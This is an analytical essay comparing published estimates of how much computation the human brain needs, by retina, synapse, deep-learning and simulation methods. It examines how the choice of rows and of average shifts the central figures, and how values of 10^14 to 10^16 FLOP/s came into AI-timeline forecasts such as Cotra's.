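Newer models of the retina need far more computing than Moravec estimated. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer neural network to predict the spikes a salamander's retina sends along the optic nerve in response to natural images. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the real responses, compared with 0.8 for the retina's own reliability. Batty and colleagues (2017) used a different kind of network on primate retinas and accounted for about 80 percent of the variation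 that a model could explain. Carlsmith estimates that networks like these would need 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole human retina, which is 10,000 to 100,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling these estimates up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

Some of this increase comes from modeling a different function. Moravec wanted to match the retina's detection of edges and motion, while the newer models predict when individual cells will fire. A robot could use edge and motion detection without those predictions. The networks may also be larger than necessary, because the compute they use depends on design choices that nobody has shown to be needed. Carlsmith points out that some image classifiers use about as much compute as the salamander network does to predict 2,500 cells (10^10 FLOP/s), yet they process much larger images and identify the objects in them. He treats the newer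 retina models as only weak evidence for high estimates.

The main objection to all of these estimates is that the retina may not be representative of the rest of the brain. It probably changes less with experience, and it specialises in one set of tasks. Its signals flow mostly in one direction, while the cortex has more connections and loops. The retina also has to fit inside the eye and let light through to the receptors. But these differences don't clearly make the scaled-up figures too low. Moravec thought evolution might have packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue because sight is so important. The neuroscientist Markus Meister told Carlsmith that the retina is not particularly simplistic compared with other neural circuits.

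### Comparisons with deep learning

Drexler applied the functional method to tasks that artificial neural networks had begun to do about as well as people. The calculation is a single division:

brain FLOP/s = FLOP/s of the AI system ÷ fraction of the brain that does the same task

Baidu's Deep Speech 2 could transcribe speech in real time with about 10^9 FLOP/s. Drexler supposed that a person uses more than 0.1 percent of the brain for this, which implies less than 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Google's translation system needed about 10^11 FLOP/s to translate a sentence every second, and assigning 1 percent of the brain to translation gives 10^13. His comparisons, which also included an image classifier, implied that a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s has between 10 and 1,000 times the brain's capacity, which puts the brain at 10^12 to 10^14. His published conclusion, which AI Impacts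 quotes, is more cautious, since it requires only that the brain be below 10^15 FLOP/s.

The fractions are the weak point. If transcribing speech used only a hundred-thousandth of the brain's capacity, the same system would imply 10^14 FLOP/s. Carlsmith compares estimating such fractions to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" Parts of the cortex also don't each handle a single task. In a study of 307 neurons in the primary visual cortex of monkeys, the image being shown explained more than 15 percent of the variation in firing for only about half of the neurons. In mice, activity in the same area also reflects how the animal is moving.

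The share of the brain a task occupies may also be a poor guide to how much arithmetic the task needs. A person multiplying two long numbers uses many neurons for something a computer does in one FLOP. Drexler's tasks avoid the worst of this problem, since brains are much better suited to understanding speech and recognising objects than to long multiplication. But the method also requires the systems to match everything the relevant part of the brain does, and people recognise far more than the thousand categories on which researchers usually test image classifiers.

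Carlsmith tried to allow for these gaps in his comparison with the image classifier EfficientNet-B2. The classifier takes about 10^9 FLOP per image, or 10^10 FLOP/s at ten images a second, which is roughly the rate at which people can recognise them. He guessed that classifying images uses between 0.003 and 1 percent of the brain's capacity, and that matching people fully would take 10 to 1,000 times more computing than the classifier uses. These guesses give a range of 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. He calls the inputs "very made-up", but finds it mildly reassuring that they have to be fairly extreme before the result goes far above 10^17.

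An efficient object detector from 2020, which locates objects as well as identifying them, uses about 300 times as many FLOP per image as EfficientNet-B2 and would have given a higher starting point. Choosing a different description of what the visual cortex does can thus raise a functional estimate by two orders of magnitude.

### Simulations

People who build brain simulations usually give higher figures. Markram's estimate for a very detailed simulation and the estimate from Ananthanarayanan's team at IBM are both at least 10^18 FLOP/s. Izhikevich estimated that his model would need about a million processors running at 384 gigahertz, which is about 4 × 10^17 operations per second if each processor performs one operation per clock cycle.

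These figures are high partly because, as Sandberg and Bostrom said of early emulations, the builders don't yet know which details they can leave out. The computer has to simulate every detail they include, even any that contribute nothing to the result. A functional estimate, by contrast, counts only the computation needed to reproduce a result that the designer has already identified.

Carlsmith uses computer chips to show how much this method can overestimate. A V100 has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles per second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might assign one FLOP per cycle to every transistor and estimate 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about 200,000 times what it can do. In a real case, programmers simulated the transistors of the 6502, a microprocessor from the 1970s. The simulated chip ran at about a thousand cycles per second on a computer that ran at about a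 billion.

The same problem could affect counts of synapses, if the brain uses groups of neurons to represent something that a computer could store as one number. But Carlsmith warns that a modeller who doesn't understand the system can also make the opposite mistake and choose a model too simple to do the job.

Time steps explain only some of the high figures. Markram updates synapses at every step. The IBM team updated neurons every millisecond but synapses only when spikes arrived, which takes less compute, yet it still estimated more than 10^18. Hardware overheads, such as moving data, may be part of the explanation. According to a 2009 press report, team member Dharmendra Modha also gave a much lower figure of 4 × 10^16 operations per second for a computer comparable to the brain. Carlsmith was unsure how Modha reached it.

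Markram's molecular estimate of 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s is 400 billion times his earlier figure because the simulation has to follow molecules as well as neurons. It is an estimate of the compute needed to simulate molecules, unlike the estimates that treat proteins or microtubules as processors.

### Ranges by method

The ranges below mix FLOP/s with other operations, as the compilations do.

| Method | Source or inputs | Operations per second |
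|---|---|---|
| Spikes through synapses, older firing rates | Freitas, Dix, Merkle, Kurzweil, Bostrom | 10^14 to 2.5 × 10^17 |
| Spikes through synapses, 0.1 to 1 spike per second | Carlsmith, with 1 to 100 FLOP per spike | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Synapses at every time step | 1-millisecond steps, one FLOP per update | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Energy per spike | Merkle | At most 2 × 10^15 |
| Retina, by what it detects | Merkle, Moravec | 10^12 to 10^14 |
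| Retina, by predicting its spikes | Neural network models, scaled up by Carlsmith | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Deep learning systems | Drexler | 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Deep learning and the visual cortex | Carlsmith | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Communication, converted from TEPS | AI Impacts | 9 × 10^15 to 3.4 × 10^17 |
| Simulation of neurons | Izhikevich, Markram, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues | 4 × 10^17 to over 10^18 |
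| Simulation of molecules | Markram | 4 × 10^29 |

Carlsmith points out that the synapse counts share a method, so a flaw in that method would affect all of them. If Lennie's firing rates are correct, all five counts worked through above are too high, by factors of between about 10 and 1,250, and so is their average.

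## How the choice of rows and of average moves the central value

The average of a list of estimates depends on which rows are included and which kind of average is used. The roadmap's appendix table is a good list to test because the three later collections started from it. The averages below are new calculations, not taken from any of the compilations.

### Three averages of twelve rows

Twelve of the table's thirteen processing rows fit on one scale if every unit counts as one FLOP. The exception is Fiala's row, which gives memory traffic in terabytes per second. Freitas's row is in bits per second, but each of his bits is one spike arriving at one synapse, so the calculation includes it. Where Sandberg and Bostrom give a range, the calculation takes the midpoint of the exponents. For example, Malickas's 10^15 to 10^18 becomes 10^16.5, or about 3 × 10^16.

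From lowest to highest, the twelve printed figures are 2 × 10^12 (Seitz), 10^13 (Merkle's retina estimate), 10^14 (both Freitas and Moravec), 2 × 10^15 (Merkle's energy estimate), 10^16 (Dix), 2 × 10^16 (Kurzweil), 3 × 10^16 (Malickas), 10^17 (Bostrom), 1.2 × 10^18 (the row without an author), 10^23 (Thagard) and 10^28 (Tuszynski).

The median of this list falls between Dix and Kurzweil, at about 1.4 × 10^16. The geometric mean is about 9 × 10^16, since the twelve exponents add up to about 203.5 and their average is 16.96. The arithmetic mean is about 8 × 10^26, which is almost exactly Tuszynski's 10^28 divided by twelve, because the other eleven rows together change it by about one part in 100,000.

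The arithmetic mean, 8 × 10^26 FLOP/s, is the correct expected requirement for someone who thinks each of the twelve rows is equally likely to give the true one. But the inclusion of Tuszynski's figure in the table is not a reason to assign it a one-in-twelve chance of being right.

Three rows have large errors. Correcting them raises Thagard's figure to 10^26, the unattributed figure to 1.2 × 10^21, and Seitz's figure to 2 × 10^16, which is the value in Martins and colleagues' list. The next table gives the averages before and after these corrections, with and without the two rows that count molecules as processors (Tuszynski's and Thagard's).

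| Rows | Number | Median | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 12 | 1.4 × 10^16 | 9 × 10^16 | 8 × 10^26 |
| As printed, without the molecule counts | 10 | 4.5 × 10^15 | 1.8 × 10^15 | 1.4 × 10^17 |
| Corrected | 12 | 2 × 10^16 | 6 × 10^17 | 8 × 10^26 |
| Corrected, without the molecule counts | 10 | 1.4 × 10^16 | 9 × 10^15 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| Corrected, without the molecule counts and the unattributed row | 9 | 10^16 | 2.4 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^16 |

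The arithmetic mean varies by ten orders of magnitude, the geometric mean by a factor of about 350 and the median by a factor of less than five. Someone who wanted a figure near 10^15 could get one by taking the geometric mean of the printed list without the two molecule counts. Dropping them cuts that mean by a factor of 50, from well above 10^16 to just above 10^15.

Correcting the three errors raises the geometric mean nearly sevenfold, because they all made the printed figures too low. Using the value implied by the inputs in Seitz's row, about 8 × 10^16, would raise the median from 2 × 10^16 to 2.5 × 10^16. Using Carlsmith's figure of 10^21 for both Thagard and Tuszynski would lower the geometric mean tenfold and the top of the range to about 10^21, but leave the median at 2 × 10^16.

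### Why the median hardly moves

Much of the median's stability comes from repeated use of the same method. Six of the twelve rows (Freitas, Dix, Kurzweil, Malickas, Seitz and Bostrom) multiply a number of synapses by a firing rate. After the corrections, five of those six lie between 10^16 and 10^17. Of the other seven figures in the table, four are lower than this cluster and three are higher, so the median falls inside it. Removing the three higher figures only lowers the median from 2 × 10^16 to 10^16.

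Adding more estimates of the same kind doesn't move the median either. Merkle also published a synapse count of 10^16, which the roadmap left out, and Fiala's row implies 10^16 synapse updates a second. *Consciousness Connects Our Brains to the Fundamental Level of the Universe*, an essay that argues for computing in microtubules, gives 10^18 for the conventional view it proposes to replace, multiplying 10^11 neurons by 10^4 synapses per neuron and 10^3 operations a second. With all three added, the list has fifteen rows and the median is still 2 × 10^16.

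Changing an assumption that the six rows share has a much larger effect, since the median is not very sensitive to a few extreme rows but can shift a lot when half the rows share an error. The six rows use firing rates from 10 to several hundred spikes a second, whereas the higher of Lennie's figures for the cortex, based on the brain's energy supply, is 0.94. Using 0.94 in all six rows, with the other six unchanged, lowers the median by a factor of about 90, to about 2 × 10^14, and the geometric mean by a factor of only about eight or nine.

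Statisticians have a simple formula for how much repetition reduces the value of an average. Suppose that n estimates have errors of the same typical size, measured in exponents, and that the correlation between any two of those errors is ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of the n estimates is then only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, six synapse counts are worth about 1.7 independent estimates, and even a thousand would be worth slightly less than two. The 0.5 is only an illustration. The six figures can't reveal the true correlation, because an error that all of them share doesn't make them disagree.

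Carlsmith writes that such an error could arise because neuroscientists tend to build theories around what their instruments can record. Adam Marblestone, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, told him that the field has the concept of a postsynaptic potential (the voltage change that a spike causes in the receiving cell) because researchers can measure it with an electrode. If neurons also do important processing that instruments can't yet detect, every count of spikes through synapses misses it. But Marblestone thought it very unlikely that neuroscience rests on a fundamental mistake.

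A shared error could also make all the counts too high. Carlsmith cites a 2017 paper by Wärnberg and Kumar, which suggests that about ten variables can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. If a computer could work with those variables directly, it might need far fewer operations than a count of every synapse implies. Carlsmith would have investigated this possibility first if he had had more time.

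Adding estimates of a different kind can change the median. The roadmap's level table gives eight figures, which range from 10^15 to 10^43 FLOP/s. Adding them to the twelve printed rows raises the median to about 3 × 10^17. The same two authors produced all eight figures with one formula, so the figures are no more independent of each other than the synapse counts are. A similar mixture might explain why Sandberg's 2016 paper *Energetics of the brain and AI* reported a median of 10^18 for AI Impacts' collection, which is 70 times the median of the appendix table as printed.

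### One vote per method

One remedy for repetition is to average the rows within each method and then weight the methods equally. The table below uses the corrected figures and the geometric mean within each method.

| Method | Number of rows | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules counted as processors | 2 | 10^27 |
| Electrical detail inside each neuron | 1 | 1.2 × 10^21 |
| Spikes through synapses | 6 | 10^16 |
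| Energy per spike | 1 | 2 × 10^15 |
| Scaling up from the retina | 2 | 3 × 10^13 |

The median of the five votes is 10^16, half the median of the twelve corrected rows. Their geometric mean is about 4 × 10^18, six times as high as before. Molecule counts now make up one of the five votes instead of two of the twelve rows, and the six synapse counts together make up one vote.

The median has so few entries that it depends heavily on each one, so its agreement with the earlier result is only weak confirmation. The energy estimate is an upper limit, so there is a good case for leaving it out of a list of central estimates. Removing it raises the median from 10^16 to about 3.5 × 10^18, because the middle of the list then falls in the wide gap between the synapse counts and the model of electrical detail. Removing the molecule counts instead lowers the median to about 5 × 10^15.

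The result also depends on how finely the methods are divided. Sandberg and Bostrom call "a straightforward multiplicative estimate" the most common approach, and note that others have applied it to microtubules and proteins too. By that description, the molecule counts, the synapse counts and the unattributed row all use one method, multiplying the number of parts by how much each one computes. Nine of the twelve rows would then be combined into a single value of about 10^19. The retina and energy estimates would supply the other two values, and the median of the three would be 2 × 10^15.

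Weighting each method equally assumes that errors are identical within a method and unrelated between methods. Weighting each row equally assumes that all errors are unrelated. Both assumptions are too simple, because the synapse-count estimates differ in their inputs and different methods share some inputs. Tuszynski, for example, uses the same figure of ten billion neurons as Freitas and Dix. A better average would weight each estimate by its likely error and its correlation with the others, but for these rows the weights would be guesses.

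Errors in different methods may also be related because of the people who make the estimates. Carlsmith has what he calls a vague impression that experts lean towards simplicity or complexity across the board. If so, someone who thinks a synapse needs only one operation per spike is also likely to think that a model can ignore the chemistry inside the cell. If that leaning is wrong, it biases every method the person uses in the same direction.

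This kind of dependence weakens one argument for high estimates. Carlsmith lists many ways in which the brain could need more computing than his range allows, such as complex processing within synapses or dendrites, and the argument is that at least one of them is probably right. Ten possibilities with a 10 percent chance each have a 65 percent chance of including at least one that is true if they are independent, but only a 10 percent chance if they are all true or all false together. Carlsmith thinks some of them are related, since a brain that does sophisticated computing at its synapses is more likely to do it in its dendrites as well.

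### Who gets into the lists

Eight of the twelve rows in the appendix table come from Bostrom, Malickas, Dix, Moravec, Freitas, Kurzweil and Merkle, so the table is not a sample of what neuroscientists think. Bostrom's figure comes from an article called "How long before superintelligence?", Malickas's from "Gradual uploading as a cognition of mind" and Dix's from "The brain and the web: A quick backup in case of accidents". Moravec's sources include an article about when computer hardware will match the human brain. Freitas wrote about the future of computers, Kurzweil about machines that would equal and surpass people, and Merkle for a nanotechnology newsletter. Thagard is outside this group, but he made his estimate in reply to Kurzweil and Moravec.

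The estimates in these compilations come from people who needed a number for a forecast or a design. Neuroscientists who think a FLOP/s figure for the brain is meaningless, or that nobody can estimate it yet, have no reason to publish one, so their views don't appear in the compilations.

An author who expects human-level machines soon might favour a low estimate, while a critic of such forecasts has a reason to favour a high one, so the effect on the average is hard to predict. Thagard's reply to such forecasts raised the estimate by a factor of millions. If many more people publish forecasts than objections, counting each row equally gives the forecasters more weight, whichever group has the better arguments.

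Some authors also have more than one row. Merkle has two, both from a single article in which he offers the retina calculation as one of several "other estimates" beside his energy argument. Replacing his two rows with their geometric mean would leave the corrected median at 2 × 10^16 but double the table's geometric mean to about 1.3 × 10^18, because both of his figures are low. The people who made the roadmap are not independent of the table either, since Bostrom and several workshop participants have their own rows.

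Carlsmith avoided some of these problems by interviewing experts. He names 33 from outside his own organisation's staff and advisers, listing 25 under neuroscience and eight under other fields. But he did not rigorously try to find a representative sample. He chose people partly for their expertise, their connections and their willingness to talk about the subject, and other interviewees recommended some of them. He warns that these selection effects "plausibly correlate with sympathy towards lower FLOP/s requirements."

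The worry is reasonable, because a neuroscientist who doubts that anyone can express the brain's work in FLOP/s may be less willing to spend an hour discussing how many it needs. But the warning indicates only the likely direction of the bias, not its size, so nobody can use it to correct the result. The interviews are also not entirely separate from the compilations, because Carlsmith spoke to Sandberg, Drexler and Robin Hanson, and AI Impacts gave him unpublished research on comparing brains with computers.

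### Whether to exclude the highest rows

The best reason for excluding the two molecule counts is that they measure what molecules could do, not what a machine would have to reproduce. This objection would apply even if the estimates had been 10^15.

Thagard's article supports leaving his row out. He compares models to maps, which need different levels of detail for different purposes. He concludes that chemistry matters to thinking, not that "computational models of the mind have to be at the molecular level". His 10^23 depends on a guess about hormones, so including it in an average treats an illustration as a best guess.

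Tuszynski and Nancy Woolf make a more ambitious case for microtubules in the opening chapter of *The Emerging Physics of Consciousness* (2006), a collection that Tuszynski edited. They argue that processing inside neurons would enormously increase the brain's computing power. One of their reasons is that a single-celled paramecium responds to its surroundings without neurons or synapses, so a cell must have some other way of handling information. That is a fair point about cells, but it doesn't show that human thought depends on 10^28 changes of protein state per second.

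Much of the chapter concerns a stronger claim, that microtubules perform quantum computing. Tuszynski and Woolf acknowledge that this theory hasn't yet been verified experimentally. They also describe the main objection, that the brain is warm, wet and noisy, and a single ion or thermal vibration can destroy a delicate quantum state. They reply that the ordered water around microtubules may shield them, and that a constant supply of energy may help, as it does in a laser. The objection is weaker against Tuszynski's 10^28, because ordinary changes in a protein's shape don't depend on such quantum states.

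The main argument against excluding rows is that people usually decide which ones are implausible after seeing the numbers. They scrutinize a figure of 10^28 because it is so far from the others, but the others in this table are close together largely because they come from the same formula. An estimate's distance from the cluster can't show whether it is wrong or is one of the few that don't share the cluster's mistakes.

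Reviewers who choose which rows to check by the size of their figures also tend to concentrate on one end of the list. The low rows have serious faults too, including Merkle's low neuron count and Moravec's low figure for the retina's weight. Removing the two highest corrected rows gives a geometric mean of 9 × 10^15. Removing the two lowest as well raises it to nearly 4 × 10^16, about four times the mean from removing only the highest.

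Whether outliers are removed before or after the arithmetic is checked can change the central value. The unattributed row is printed as 1.2 × 10^18, which is only twelve times Bostrom's figure and hardly stands out. The corrected value is 1.2 × 10^21, more than four orders of magnitude above the synapse counts. Someone who removed outliers first would therefore keep the row, while someone who checked the arithmetic first would probably remove it. Removing it lowers the geometric mean of the remaining rows from 9 × 10^15 to 2.4 × 10^15.

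AI Impacts, by contrast, kept every row in its range, including those it doubted. This avoids choosing rows by their results, but it means Tuszynski's row sets the top of the range.

Choosing rows by what they measure is easier to defend than choosing them by size, as long as the same rule applies to every row. For task performance, the rule could require some reason to think that the brain's abilities depend on the events being counted. The molecule counts fail this test, and so does the unattributed row unless someone shows that those abilities depend on electrical detail inside each neuron. The other nine rows have a median of 10^16 and a geometric mean of 2.4 × 10^15.

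For emulation, the same rule could keep the unattributed row, since an emulation may have to reproduce the detail in that row. The ten remaining rows would then have a median of 1.4 × 10^16 and a geometric mean of 9 × 10^15. Neither is a good estimate of the compute an emulation needs, because the other nine rows leave out nearly all of that detail.

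## How 10^14, 10^15 and 10^16 became working figures

Moravec reached 10^14 by scaling up from the retina, Kurzweil added a margin to his own estimates and settled on 10^16, and Carlsmith multiplied a few inputs to get a range with 10^15 in the middle. None of them got his figure by averaging other people's estimates. Later authors reused these figures, sometimes to answer a different question.

### Bostrom's two bounds

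In *Power and Presence*, a book chapter on the arrival of intelligent machines, Moravec (1998) rated living and artificial thinkers by the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic their behaviour. He put the human brain at perhaps 100 million MIPS "of efficient computation", or 10^14 instructions per second. He was therefore estimating roughly the least computing that a well-written program would need to do what a brain does.

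Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, compared Moravec's figure of 10^14 operations per second with his own synapse-based estimate of 10^17. He treated 10^17 as an upper bound, the compute needed to simulate every neuron individually, and 10^14 as a lower bound. The lower bound allows only 1,000 operations per second for each of the brain's 10^11 neurons. He attributed the thousandfold gap to redundancy. Large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise, so a program might replace a thousand neurons with one efficient module.

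Neither bound is strict. Bostrom expected the cortex to be more redundant than the retina, because evolution has probably optimised a simple task like detecting edges more thoroughly than higher thought. If he was right, a program could save even more computation in the cortex, and the true requirement could be below 10^14. The upper bound assumes that a simulation advances in 10-millisecond steps. Bostrom acknowledged in a note that 1-millisecond steps would raise it tenfold, but he kept the figure because his other inputs seemed too high.

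He needed the two figures only to predict when supercomputers would match a brain, so he had no reason to pick a value between them. The fastest machine in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. He calculated that if speed doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach 10^14 between 2004 and 2008, and 10^17 between about 2015 and 2024. (The later dates fit the unrounded product of his inputs, 2.5 × 10^17; exactly 10^17 would give about 2014 and 2022.) The thousandfold difference between the figures moved the date by only 11 to 16 years, and he could conclude that the hardware would probably exist by about 2025 whichever bound was right.

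In another article, *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom used an upper-end estimate of 10^17 and predicted that supercomputers would reach it before 2019. He added that "the exact numbers don't matter much here", since he only wanted to show that human-level computing power would almost certainly arrive well before 2050. The roadmap's appendix table lists 10^17 as an ordinary estimate, so anyone who averages the table treats his upper bound as his best guess.

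### Kurzweil's cautious figure

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) contains several estimates, which Carlsmith quotes in his endnotes. Two use the functional method. Lloyd Watts and his colleagues had written software that reproduced part of the human auditory system with about 10^11 calculations per second. Kurzweil took that part to be 0.1 percent of the brain and got 10^14 for the whole brain. A simulation at the University of Texas needed 10^8 calculations per second for a piece of cerebellum with 10^4 neurons, or 10^4 per neuron. For 10^11 neurons, that gives 10^15.

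Kurzweil then adopted 10^16 as a more cautious figure for matching the brain's functions. It is ten times the higher of the two estimates and a hundred times the lower. The size of this margin is a judgment about how far such estimates might be wrong, not a measurement.

He could also reach about 10^16 by counting connections. He assumed 10^14 of them, each able to act again after five milliseconds, which gives 2 × 10^16 events per second. But this assumes that every connection always works at its maximum rate. At firing rates consistent with Lennie's energy figures, the same count gives 10^14 or less, so the two methods give similar results only because he assumed a rate that is probably far too high.

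Kurzweil used 10^19 for reproducing a particular person. He had one figure for task performance and a higher one for something closer to emulation, but only the lower one became a common working figure. In his 2012 book he went back to 10^14. He supposed that each of the cortex's "pattern recognisers" needs 3,000 calculations per cycle and runs 100 cycles a second, which gives 10^14 for about 300 million recognisers.

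A high figure is cautious for a forecaster who wants to avoid announcing too early that computers have matched the brain, but a low one is cautious for someone preparing for the earliest plausible date, or for the largest number of digital minds that existing computers could run.

### How Carlsmith reached 10^15

Carlsmith divided the brain's work into four parts and gave each a budget.

| Part | Quantity | FLOP for each | FLOP/s |
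|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of spikes at synapses | 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second | 1 to 100 | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Deciding when neurons fire | 10^11 neurons | 100 to 10^6 per second | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Learning | 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second | Under 1 to 100 | Under 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Other signalling | Not counted | Not counted | No meaningful addition |

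Carlsmith explains in an endnote that he didn't work out the first three ranges independently. He began with one FLOP per spike through a synapse, then noted how much a margin of ten to a hundred times would cover. Adding the three ranges would give 3 × 10^13 to 3 × 10^17. He thought that would suggest more precision than such rough inputs justify, so he kept 10^13 to 10^17 for the total.

The fourth part covers any computing the brain might do with signals other than ordinary spikes at synapses. Carlsmith adds nothing for it, though his reasons vary in strength. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons, so even if each needed as much computing as a neuron, they would only about double the budget. According to one estimate he cites, each uses only about 3 percent as much energy as a neuron. Neuropeptides, which are larger signalling molecules, spread slowly to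 whole groups of cells, and it may take about 400 spikes to release a single packet of them. The electric fields around neurons seem to shift a neighbour's voltage by less than half a millivolt, while a resting neuron is about 15 millivolts below its firing threshold.

The case for leaving out electrical synapses, channels that let current pass directly between cells, is weaker. A program may have to update them at every time step. If each step is one millisecond and ordinary synapses receive one spike per second, electrical synapses would have to be about a thousand times rarer than ordinary ones to avoid dominating the total. Carlsmith left them out mainly because experts seemed to treat them as minor. He gives much the same reason for leaving out the other mechanisms, and admits that the field's attitude could come from outdated assumptions or the limits of its experiments. The fourth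 budget therefore depends more on what neuroscientists currently emphasise than on a calculation.

In his conclusion, Carlsmith writes that simple models that count one FLOP per spike through a synapse need 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s, and that fairly brain-like models might need 10^15 to 10^17, especially to cover learning. He finds it plausible that less than 10^13 is enough, because neurons are noisy and redundant and a program might not have to model each one. He sees little positive evidence that a machine needs more than 10^17. His central value, 10^15, is the top of the range for simple models and the bottom of the range for brain-like ones.

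10^15 is also the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, of Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17. A range like his can narrow when each input is given a probability distribution, which Carlsmith did not do. If the number of synapses, the firing rate and the FLOP per spike vary independently, and every exponent within each input's range is equally likely, the median of their product is 10^15, and 90 percent of the probability lies between about 7 × 10^13 and 1.4 × 10^16. The extremes are unlikely because they require all three inputs to be near the same end of their ranges.

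That interval nearly matches the 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP/s that most later work uses. The narrowing is legitimate if the inputs are independent and the method is sound. But the calculation gives no probability to values above 10^17, because it leaves out the possibility that counting spikes through synapses is the wrong approach.

### What his probabilities refer to

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's task performance, and gives less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required. These probabilities allow for the method being wrong.

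The 10^21 figure is close to two others that Carlsmith reached by different methods. One is based on work by Beniaguev and colleagues, who in 2020 trained an artificial neural network to reproduce the behaviour of a detailed model of a single cortical neuron. The network needed about 10^10 FLOP/s, so 10^11 such neurons would need about 10^21 FLOP/s. He gives this result little weight on its own, partly because the network had to predict individual spikes very precisely and a smaller one might be enough.

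The other is a physical limit based on the energy needed to erase information, which is at least 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit at body temperature. A computer running on the brain's 20 watts could therefore erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second. An ordinary 8-bit FLOP erases at least eight bits, so the computer could perform at most about 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith does not treat this as a strict ceiling on the compute required for the brain's tasks, because the brain need not use operations that resemble ordinary FLOPs.

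A small chance of a very high requirement hardly affects a median but can dominate an arithmetic mean. If a requirement of 10^21 FLOP/s had a 5 percent probability, which Carlsmith allows, the mean would be at least 5 × 10^19, or 50,000 times his central value. His 10^15 is therefore a poor guide to the expected requirement.

His median near 10^15 also has a narrower meaning than its later use suggests. It is his best guess for the FLOP/s needed to run one specific type of brain model, which he chose because it best fits the evidence from the mechanistic method. He gave no median for the minimum FLOP/s that could match the brain, because estimating it would require knowing how efficient algorithms can become.

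### Cotra's forecast

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his figure in a 2020 draft report estimating when transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, would arrive. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary written with her feedback, she treated computing power as a key bottleneck to progress. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, reduced her method to two questions in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*: how much would it cost to train a model the size of a human brain to do the hardest work people do, and when will someone be able to afford it?

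Cotra raised 10^15 tenfold to allow for machines being less efficient than brains, which gave a median of about 10^16 FLOP/s for running a transformative model. Kurzweil also used 10^16 as his working figure, but his margin was meant to cover errors in his estimates of the brain.

An error in the brain figure can grow in such a forecast because training involves running a model many times. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played about 5 million games of Go against itself. A model that takes ten times as much computing to run takes ten times as much to train on the same data, and more if larger models also need more data. Cotra accounted for some of this uncertainty by using a distribution centred on the median, not the median alone. AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview with her, describes her model as probabilistic.

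Her forecast assumed that developers would produce transformative AI in a single training run. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a long blog review, she thought a scenario more like the Industrial Revolution might be likelier, but considered the single run a useful upper bound. She later gave reasons for using it as a lower bound, and compromised by treating it as a central estimate.

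The same review describes the first step of the method as "figuring out how much computation the human brain does". Carlsmith had avoided that question and asked how much computation is enough to do the brain's tasks. The answer to both questions can be 10^15, but a reader who knows only the first question will mistake an estimate of how much is enough for a measurement of how much the brain does.

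For predicting when AI will arrive, Carlsmith would prefer a third quantity, the FLOP/s that the first human-built systems will use when they match people at these tasks. He considers functional estimates especially relevant to this quantity and mechanistic estimates less so. Cotra's starting figure of 10^15, however, comes mainly from the mechanistic method. She multiplied it by ten to try to convert brain compute into the compute those first systems will use, but estimates of brain compute can't show whether ten is the right factor.

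### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that brains and AI systems use computing so differently that the amount one uses is no guide to the amount the other will need. He compared the method to forecasting from electric power. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect human-level AI to appear in the first year that computers could draw that much.

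Karnofsky replied the same month that much of this criticism targeted assumptions Cotra's report didn't make. He used the report mainly to set a bound. If training a brain-sized model on enough data would probably work, transformative AI is likely to arrive by the time someone can afford the training, and it could arrive earlier if researchers find a cheaper way. On this reading, developers don't have to build anything that resembles a brain.

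Yudkowsky's objection is strong against anyone who uses 10^15 FLOP/s to predict when advanced AI will arrive. Carlsmith makes a similar point. He thinks that computers with enough FLOP/s probably exist already, so superintelligent aliens limited to our hardware could write the software, but that we can infer very little from this about when people will write it. The objection is weaker against treating 10^15 or 10^16 only as an amount that would be enough, because a design that needs less compute would not refute that claim.

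But Karnofsky's bound depends on the assumption that training on an affordable scale would find the right software, as well as on having enough FLOP/s. Compilations of brain estimates contain no evidence about that assumption. If the required training were much larger than Cotra allowed, her dates could be too early even if her figure for the brain were exactly right.

### Citations that drop the range

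Liu and Writer reduce a range of estimates to a single figure when they cite Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. Their article on the EA Forum is the script of an educational video about whole brain emulation, and it mostly follows the roadmap. They write that Sandberg and Bostrom found other researchers' best estimates to be "around 1 quadrillion (10^15) operations per second", comparable to one high-end graphics processor in 2023.

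The roadmap's appendix table doesn't support that summary. The twelve estimates that can be put on one scale have a median of 1.4 × 10^16, and the only one within a factor of three of 10^15 is Merkle's upper limit of 2 × 10^15. The level table lists 10^15, but for a model without individual spikes. Carlsmith's central value is a more likely source for the figure. Liu and Writer also cite his report, but for a different point.

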